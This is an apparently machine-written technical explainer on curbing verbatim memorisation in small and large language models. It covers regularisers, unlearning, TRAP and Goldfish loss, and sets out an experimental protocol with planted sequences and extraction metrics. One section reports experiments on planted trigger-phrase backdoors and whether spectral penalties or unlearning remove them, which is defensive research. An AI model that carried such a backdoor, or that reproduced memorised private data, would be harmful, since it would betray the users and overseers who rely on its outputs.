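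The experiments used two kinds of small model. The arithmetic models, with about 800,000 parameters, learned number sequences in which each term is a fixed multiple of the previous one, modulo 20,134. The text models, with about 7 million parameters, learned from Wikipedia. For both kinds, 1,000 training sequences were altered by shifting randomly chosen tokens up or down by one place in the vocabulary. The text data contained up to 1,000 copies of each altered sequence. A sequence counted as memorised if the model, given the first half of the original, produced the altered second half exactly.

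| Method | Arithmetic, memorised | Arithmetic, accuracy | Text, memorised | Text, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay only | 34.7% | 97.0% | 13.1% | 56.9 |
| Spectral norm regularisation | 0.05% | 96.8% | 16.5% | 57.6 |
| Loss truncation | 12.0% | 95.3% | 12.9% | 57.3 |
| Example-tied dropout | 0% | 41.6% | 0% | Infinite |
| Further training on clean data | 0% | 97.0% | 0% | 51.8 |
| BalancedSubnet (unlearning) | 0.06% | 96.1% | 0% | 57.2 |

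Loss truncation skips the training examples with the highest loss. Example-tied dropout reserves some weights for individual examples and deletes those weights after training. In these models, the deletion removed the memorised examples but also made the models unusable.

Spectral norm regularisation eliminated nearly all the memorisation in the arithmetic models with almost no loss of accuracy. In the text models, the memorisation rate was 3.5 percentage points higher with regularisation than without it. That rise could be due to chance, since there were three runs and no reported spread, but there is no sign of a benefit.

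The slope argument could explain the difference. An altered arithmetic sequence is an exception to a rule that about 18,000 unaltered sequences follow, many of them with similar digits, so smoothness strongly favours following the rule over memorising the exception. A Wikipedia passage follows no such rule and has few close neighbours, so a network may need very little slope to memorise its continuation. However, the weight penalty may not have made the text models smoother, because transformers normalise their values at every layer, which can cancel much of the effect of smaller weights. Sakarvadia and colleagues did not measure the models' Jacobians, so their results cannot rule this out.

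### Backdoors are not isolated memories

Sakarvadia and colleagues also planted backdoors, in which a trigger phrase is always followed by the same repeated token. Spectral norm regularisation did not reduce this behaviour in the arithmetic models, which reproduced 99.5% of the backdoored sequences without the penalty and 99.8% with it. This is weak evidence about memorisation because the models had not trained on the test sequences, so a model could reproduce them by learning one general rule about the trigger.

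For text, the published table shows backdoors falling from 100% to 16.5% with the spectral penalty. This figure is unreliable because it is almost identical to the penalty's result on altered text (16.53% and 16.54%, both with a perplexity of 57.60), and because the paper's discussion concludes that the penalty did not substantially prevent memorisation in the text models. The entry for loss truncation looks doubtful for similar reasons.

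The penalty strength chosen for text models was the one with the lowest sum of perplexity and memorisation. For arithmetic models, the formula selects the highest sum of accuracy and memorisation, which would favour settings that memorise more. This is probably a misprint, but if the formula was used as written, a different strength might have done better against the arithmetic backdoors.

### Removing memories after training

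Unlearning did better than any method used during training. BalancedSubnet searches for a small set of weights whose removal raises the loss on memorised sequences but keeps it low on other text, then sets those weights to zero. This took 6 seconds for the arithmetic model and 93 seconds for the text model, whereas spectral norm regularisation had added about four hours to the arithmetic model's training and 40 minutes to the text model's. BalancedSubnet also removed the text backdoors, although perplexity rose from 63.2 to 71.9.

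The method also reduced memorisation in larger models. On a set of known memorised passages, it cut the share that Pythia 2.8B reproduced from 53.5% to 9.1%, while perplexity rose from 22.0 to 23.0. For Pythia 6.9B, the share fell from 89.3% to 6.5% and perplexity rose from 19.5 to 22.7.

The comparison is not quite even, because BalancedSubnet needs a list of the sequences to remove. A company can use it to remove passages it knows its model has memorised, but not unknown phone numbers that may be somewhere in its data. A general penalty during training would be most valuable in the second case.

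Sakarvadia and colleagues conclude that regularisers are unlikely to prevent memorisation in full-sized models. That seems fair for the three they tested, but they did not test a penalty on the Jacobian or the input gradient.

### No direct trial found

A limited search of preprints in December 2026 found no trial that trained a language model with a Jacobian or input-gradient penalty and then measured verbatim memorisation. One may exist, but these penalties are not among the usual defences. *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) lists the current strategies as data deduplication, differential privacy, unlearning and model editing.

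Other recent work acts on the model after training. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) removes redundant attention heads and counts how many known training sequences the model still reproduces. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) changes the model's internal activations while it generates text. *Adaptive Token-Weighted Differential Privacy for LLMs* (2025) instead acts during training, giving sensitive tokens more protection than others. It made a planted secret much harder to pick out from alternatives.

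The best result at full scale comes from the Goldfish loss, which leaves a pseudorandom selection of tokens out of the training loss. The model never learns to predict those tokens from the passage, so it tends to make a mistake at one of them when it tries to recite the text. *Apertus* (2025) describes language models with 8 and 70 billion parameters trained this way. The training data included planted book passages, some repeated 128 times, and neither model showed any verbatim memorisation of them, even after prompts of up to 5,000 tokens.

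Lower validation loss does not establish that a model recites less of its training text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) proposes a masking method that should make a model rely less on details specific to one training text. It supports the method with a theoretical model and improvements in validation loss, but does not report how much training text the model recites.

### Penalising an advantage over a reference model

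A penalty can also target memorisation itself, without going through sensitivity. In September 2026, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, proposed one for fine-tuning on private records. They split the records at random into two halves and train a reference model on one half. They then train the target model, the one for release, on the other half, and compare the probabilities that the two models give to each token $x_t$:

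$$A_t=\ln p_{\text{target}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\ln p_{\text{ref}}(x_t\mid x_{<t}).$$

The target and reference models can both learn the usual format of phone numbers, so that knowledge cancels out in the advantage $A_t$. Only the target was trained on a particular applicant's number. If the target gives the next digit a probability of 0.9 and the reference gives it 0.1, $A_t$ is ln 9, or about 2.2. If both models complete a common phrase with a probability of 0.9, $A_t$ is zero. A penalty on the loss gradient would treat the two tokens much the same, because the target gives both a high probability.

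The training loss for each token is

$$-\ln p_{\text{target}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})+w\,\max(0,\,A_t-\epsilon),$$

where $w$ is the strength of the penalty and ε the advantage it tolerates. Below the threshold, the token trains the model as usual. Above it, the token's gradient shrinks by a factor of $1-w$, so at $w=1$ the token stops influencing the model and at $w=2$ training pushes its probability back down. If every token in a ten-digit number stays below a threshold of 0.1, the target can be at most $e^{10\times0.1}$, or 2.7, times as likely as the reference to produce the whole number. Nothing forces training to keep every token below the threshold, however.

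Before any penalty is added, the average advantage over all training tokens equals, in expectation, the gap between test and training loss. It is also an unbiased but noisy estimate of counterfactual memorisation, and computing it requires two models, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained 400 per dataset.

### Sensitive details in essays and medical cases

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested the penalty on student essays containing real names and contact details, and on medical cases to which they had added made-up patient identifiers. In the medical test, they gave the model only the identifier and asked for the diagnosis, so it could answer reliably only from memory. A third dataset had 2,000 job applications, 1% of which asked for an applicant's favourite number. The answer was a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere in the application.

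They scored memorisation by how well an attacker could tell secrets in the training data from similar secrets outside it. On their scale, 0 means the attacker does no better than guessing and 1 means it separates the two perfectly. If a training secret scores higher than an outside one 80% of the time, the result is 0.6. They used four such scores and reported the worst.

Stopping training when validation loss was lowest removed much of the memorisation, but it protected rare secrets least, because the majority of the data determines the validation loss. All the comparisons therefore start from models stopped at that point. Most general-purpose regularisers, including weight decay and dropout, left memorisation close to its original level. Differential privacy reduced memorisation to the level of an untrained model only when it also removed most of the benefit of fine-tuning. TRAP removed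 most of the memorisation with little harm to performance. On the favourite numbers, it came close to the untrained level while raising the loss on new data by only a few thousandths. Combining TRAP with LoRA worked even better on the essays. The favourite-number test had only 20 training secrets, so small differences between the best methods on that test mean little.

The method in this comparison most similar to an input-sensitivity penalty was NEFTune, which adds random noise to the embedded input during training. NEFTune was among the regularisers that mostly made little difference, which is mildly discouraging for Jacobian penalties. But a penalty on the logit Jacobian, unlike training on noisy inputs, would not weaken when the model makes confident predictions.

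The Goldfish loss was in that group too, despite its success in Apertus. The two tests measure different things, and a method can prevent long copies while leaving short private details exposed. If a loss leaves out a quarter of the tokens at random, a 50-token passage is almost certain to contain a gap, which can spoil an exact recitation, but a three-token secret has a 42% chance of having no gap.

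TRAP adds one forward pass through the reference model to each training step, which increases the computation per step by about a third. Since each model trains on half the data, the whole procedure takes about a sixth more computation than training one model on all the data for the same number of passes over it. TRAP offers no formal guarantee, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who knows about the defence and adapts to it. The released model learns from only half the records, although it had a better balance of performance and memorisation than the other methods, which used all of them.

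## Setting up a run and checking that memorisation fell

A small team can test whether a Jacobian penalty reduces verbatim memorisation by planting random sequences in the training text of a small language model, training the model with and without the penalty, and counting how many sequences each version reproduces. Most of the test can be taken from published experiments. The numbers below are starting points, to adjust after a pilot run.

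| Part | Starting point |
|---|---|
| Model | Transformer with 8 layers, a width of 512 and a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens (about 30 million weights) |
| Training text | 4,000 steps of 64 texts with 512 tokens each, or 131 million tokens, with duplicates removed |
| Planted sequences | 100 each at 0, 1, 4, 16 and 64 copies, and 25 at 256 copies |
| Held-out text | 1 million tokens of ordinary text |
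| Penalty | Squared Jacobian norm of the logits, one random probe per text, every fourth step |
| Repeats | 5 random seeds for each setting in the final comparison |

In *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, Shin and Kim (2026) trained models with 134 million weights on a single GPU in about three hours each. The model in the table needs roughly a fifth as much computation, so 40 runs should take a day or two.

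### Planting the sequences

Each planted sequence has 64 tokens. The first 60 are drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, following *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026), and the last four are the digits of a random code. A model cannot predict random text by generalising, so its expected loss on random tokens it has never seen is at least ln 10,000, or 9.21 per token. An average loss well below that on the planted sequences must therefore come from training on them.

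The code must not appear earlier in the same text. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on examples in which the input already contained the code. The models learned to copy it and, even after 64 repetitions, could barely recall it when it was removed from the input.

The team assigns the sequences to the copy counts at random, so the sequences with zero copies form a matched held-out set. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, used this design for models with up to 8 billion parameters. They inserted each planted text whole between two ordinary documents and put at most one in each training sequence. In this run, the 14,900 copies replace ordinary text, so the amount of training stays the same. The copies make up 0.7% of the tokens, well below the 3% at which repeated text can start to harm a model, according to earlier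 work that Wei and colleagues cite.

Every run in a comparison should use the same planted sequences in the same places. When Schwarzschild and colleagues moved eight copies of each code from the first fifth of training to the last, a model recalled the codes much better. Another model, trained with a decaying learning rate, recalled them worse when they came later. Adding frequently repeated codes also made a model remember the rarer ones better. Results from planted sequences can therefore be used to compare two training methods, but they do not give a general number of copies at which a model memorises.

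### Three measurements

Exposure measures how highly a model ranks the true code among all the alternatives. The program gives the model the first 60 tokens of a planted sequence, computes the probability of each of the 10,000 possible codes, and ranks them. If the true code has rank $r$,

$$\text{exposure}=\log_2 10{,}000-\log_2 r .$$

A code ranked 16th has an exposure of 13.29 − 4 = 9.29 bits, and a code ranked first has the maximum, 13.29. The ranking takes 1,111 next-token predictions: one for the first digit, 10 for the second, 100 for the third and 1,000 for the fourth. Codes that were not in the training data get random ranks, and their exposure averages about 1.44 bits. A much higher average in the group with zero copies suggests a leak or a bug.

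The extraction rate is the share of planted sequences that the model reproduces from a prefix. The program supplies the first 32 tokens of a sequence, generates 32 more by taking the model's most probable token each time, and checks whether they exactly match the next 32 tokens of the sequence. If 41 of the 100 sequences with 64 copies match, the rate for that group is 41%. Eichin and colleagues used the same lengths. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith, 2026) used 50 tokens for each half and excluded any sequence that the model could already reproduce before fine-tuning. This exclusion matters for a team that starts from a pre-trained model and plants real text.

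Exact matching misses weak memorisation. For some passages, Wei and colleagues could detect memorisation in an 8-billion-parameter model from the loss at 4 copies, but from exact reproduction only at 16. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) uses a looser test, counting a sequence as memorised if the model predicts 90% of its tokens correctly when given the true preceding ones. For a 32-token ending, that means 29 tokens.

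Held-out loss measures how well the model predicts ordinary text outside the training set. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives each correct token. If three tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and the average is 1.39.

The sequences in a run share one set of weights, so their results are not independent. The team should instead compare runs with and without the penalty, paired by seed. Suppose that, over five seeds, the penalty changes the extraction rate by −12, −7, −15, −4 and −10 percentage points. The mean change is −9.6, with a 95% confidence interval from −14.9 to −4.3. With three seeds, a common number in published work, the same mean and spread would give an interval from −20.2 to +1.0, which includes zero.

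### The pilot run

The team should first train once without the penalty and check that the model reproduces some, but not all, of the sequences in at least one group, because the penalty cannot reduce memorisation that did not occur. In *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026), planted tokens left no detectable trace in fine-tuned models after up to 64 repetitions. In another test with larger adapters, even 4,096 repetitions never made a planted token the model's top prediction.

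If it reproduces none, the team can add copies or use more unusual text. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes a much denser design, which attaches random sequences to 100 short stories and repeats them 128 times in a training run of about 16 million tokens.

The team can also use the pilot to check the slope argument with little compute, by comparing the Jacobian norm at sequences with 64 copies and at those with none. If the function is no steeper at the memorised sequences, a penalty at the training points has little excess slope to reduce, although the function could still be steep between those points.

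### Choosing layers, probes and frequency

The logits are the safest output to differentiate, because they are hard to rescale without changing the predictions. A model could still make its embeddings ten times longer and compensate in the next layer, which would cut the Jacobian tenfold without changing any prediction. Scaling every embedding to a fixed length and differentiating with respect to the scaled vector prevents this.

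A second experiment could add the hidden layers to the penalty, measured after normalisation. Jukić and Šnajder weighted the layers to preserve a pre-trained model's smoothness, but a model trained from scratch has no learned pattern to preserve, so using the same penalty strength for every layer is a reasonable default.

Each probe adds about as much arithmetic in the linear layers as an ordinary training step, so $P$ probes every $k$ steps increase it by a fraction of about

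$$\frac{P}{k}.$$

Using one probe every fourth step adds 25% to the arithmetic, as does using four probes every sixteenth step. Using one probe more often is usually better, because each application also samples new texts. Averaging over 64 similar texts cuts the worst-case relative error of a single probe to about 18%.

Work on image generators provides some evidence that applying the penalty occasionally is enough. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019) found no harm from applying a gradient penalty only once every 16 batches. *ROAD* (2026) uses one new probe per image and the same interval, and multiplies the penalty by 16 to compensate. With several probes, the program has to square each result before averaging. Averaging the results of four probes before squaring would make the penalty a quarter of its proper size.

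Multiplying the penalty makes the updates uneven, which is a reason to start by applying it every fourth step. Many training programs clip the weight gradient, shortening it if it exceeds a set length. A penalty multiplied by 16 is more likely to trigger clipping, which weakens the task gradient as well.

### Setting λ from the gradients

The right λ depends on the units of the penalty, so a value from another paper is of little use. A better guide is the ratio between the two weight gradients,

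$$\rho=\frac{\lambda\,\lVert\nabla_w R\rVert}{\lVert\nabla_w \mathcal L\rVert},$$

where $R$ is the penalty without λ and $\mathcal L$ is the task loss. The team picks a target for ρ, measures both gradients and solves for λ. If the task gradient has length 0.8 and the penalty gradient has length 400, a target of 0.1 gives

$$\lambda=\frac{0.1\times0.8}{400}=0.0002 .$$

On every fourth step the program uses 0.0008, so the penalty's gradient is then 40% as long as the task's.

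The measurement should come after the first few hundred steps, because both gradients change quickly at the beginning. Each gradient should be averaged over about 20 batches before taking its length, since noise increases the length of a single-batch gradient. The team can then try targets of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 with one seed each. Using new seeds and new planted sequences for the final runs prevents a lucky choice of λ from inflating the result.

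*Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025) instead describes the balance by the ratio of the penalty to the task term. That ratio is easier to record but less informative, because a term can be large and still have almost no gradient. The gradient ratio is also only approximate with an optimiser such as AdamW, which rescales each weight's update.

The ratio will drift during training and is worth recording every hundred steps. Keeping λ fixed makes the runs easier to interpret than adjusting it automatically. *Taking Control of Intra-class Variation in Conditional GANs Under Weak Supervision* (2018) describes a rule that halved λ whenever input gradients were too small. They were small at the start of training, so λ shrank until the computer rounded it to zero, and doubling could not raise it again. Adding or subtracting a fixed amount instead solved the problem.

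### Equal compute

A penalised run of 4,000 steps takes about as much arithmetic as 5,000 ordinary steps. One control should therefore be a 5,000-step run without the penalty, using additional text and the same number of planted copies. This control could rival the penalty at reducing memorisation, because the extra text dilutes the planted sequences. Wei and colleagues found that models trained on five times as much text memorised less at the same number of copies.

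The team should also compare measured GPU time, which can differ from the calculated estimate. The penalty uses extra memory, but the penalised runs should keep the same batch size as the unpenalised ones, because batch size can itself affect memorisation. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), larger batches increased verbatim recall, mostly for sequences that the model had seen more than 32 times. If a full batch doesn't fit in memory, the team can process it in several parts and add up the gradients.

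### Equal held-out loss

A model that learns less from its training text usually memorises less of it, and a model trained with a learning rate of zero memorises nothing. If a penalty lowers the extraction rate but raises the held-out loss, it may simply have slowed all learning.

Downey, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Planting and Mitigating Memorized Content in Predictive-Text Language Models*, published enough detail to see the difference. They planted 50 sensitive sentences in the training data of small recurrent networks, then counted how many of the sentences a network could complete with the right last two words. One of their defences was a strong L2 penalty, which acts on the squared weights like weight decay. The first column gives the number of training examples that contained each sentence:

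| Examples per sentence | 30 million weights, baseline | 30 million weights, strong L2 | 14 million weights, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 29 | 0 | 9 |
| 128 | 46 | 10 | 31 |
| 256 | 50 | 47 | 48 |
| Held-out loss | 3.90 | 4.14 | 4.12 |

At 128 examples, the L2 penalty cut the number of completed sentences from 46 to 10. But the smaller network, which had almost the same held-out loss as the penalised one, completed only 31. So weaker learning might account for 15 of the 36 sentences no longer completed, leaving 21 for the penalty itself. At 256 examples, weaker learning might account for almost all of the reduction.

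A smaller network is an imperfect control because size itself affects memorisation. A shorter run of the full-sized network avoids this problem, but it has to include every planted copy. A checkpoint saved at step 3,000 of the main run is therefore unsuitable, since that model has been trained on only about three quarters of the copies. Including every copy in a shorter run makes them a larger share of the text, which probably increases memorisation. Because the two controls have different flaws, outperforming both is much stronger evidence for the penalty than outperforming only one.

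However, a higher held-out loss does not prove that a penalty has failed. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave every training image an extra random label and penalised networks whose internal features allowed a small classifier to recover it. The penalty reduced recovery to chance on two datasets. Test accuracy rose by 1.5 points on ImageNet but did not improve on CIFAR-100. Comparing networks at equal loss is therefore more informative than looking at the loss alone.

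### Simpler rivals

The penalty also has to compete with methods that are easier to use, and each of them deserves as much tuning as λ.

The usual weight decay setting, chosen for the lowest held-out loss, is too weak for a fair test. In Downey and colleagues' experiments, L2 regularisation clearly reduced memorisation only at 10 to 20 times that strength. It did not help when they fine-tuned a pre-trained transformer.

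**Early stopping** matters most when a model sees its data several times. Stopping at the lowest validation loss may be too late, because *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) found that much of the memorisation happens before that point. The paper proposes watching for partial matches with short runs of training tokens instead.

**Removing data.** Deleting exact duplicates would leave one copy of each planted sequence, so a control run with single copies shows the best result deduplication could achieve. A penalty is worth its computation only if it helps with repeats that deduplication misses. Downey and colleagues imitated such repeats by adding a random word and punctuation mark to the end of each training example. Borkar and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which sequences a model would memorise during fine-tuning.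 Removing the riskiest ones beforehand substantially reduced memorisation, with almost no loss of performance.

**Input noise.** Shin and Kim replaced 15% of the input tokens with random ones while training on artificial sequences for about 65 epochs. For sequences of medium predictability, the final held-out loss fell from 10.02 to 7.32, but the share of 50-token training passages that the model reproduced rose from 55% to 79%. A team that measured only the loss would have concluded that noise reduced memorisation. Gaussian noise on the embeddings is a closer alternative to the Jacobian penalty and is worth testing in a separate run.

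### Signs of failure

*The penalised estimate falls, but an independent one does not.* Every 500 steps, a separate program should estimate the Jacobian norm with about 20 new probes, dropout switched off and 32-bit arithmetic. If the training program reuses the same probe by mistake, training can remove input sensitivity only from the combination of outputs that the probe tests. In a model with ten outputs that respond equally strongly to perpendicular changes in the input, this would bring the penalty to zero but lower the true squared norm by only 10%. If the independent estimate falls on training texts but not on held-out ones, the model may have become less sensitive only around the texts used to compute the penalty.

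*The penalty never changes the weights.* A penalty gradient of exactly zero usually means that the software discarded its record of the backward pass.

When the penalty covers hidden layers, their representations can shrink, so the program should also record the typical size of each layer's output. If the Jacobian norm falls from 40 to 4 while the output size falls from 1 to 0.1, their ratio is still 40, and the layer is no less sensitive relative to the size of its output.

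*Probe noise swamps the signal.* Cui and colleagues warn that noisy estimates can hinder training. To check, the team computes the penalty's weight gradient twice on the same batch with different probes, and measures the cosine similarity of the two results. If the true gradient has length $s$ and the noise has length $n$, the similarity is about

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+n^2}.$$

With $s=3$ and $n=4$, the similarity is 0.36. Averaging four probes halves the noise and raises the similarity to 0.69. A value near zero means the penalty is mostly adding random motion to the weights. In that case, held-out loss tends to worsen as λ rises, while the independent norm hardly falls.

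*Sensitivity falls, but the model still reproduces the planted sequences.* If the independent norm has dropped but the extraction rate matches that of an unpenalised model with the same held-out loss, the penalty has not reduced verbatim memorisation. The model may be flat around each memorised sequence and steep further away. The team can check for this by measuring the norm at points between sequences. Alternatively, the logits may have become smaller, which lowers the norm without changing the most probable token, so the model still outputs the same text.
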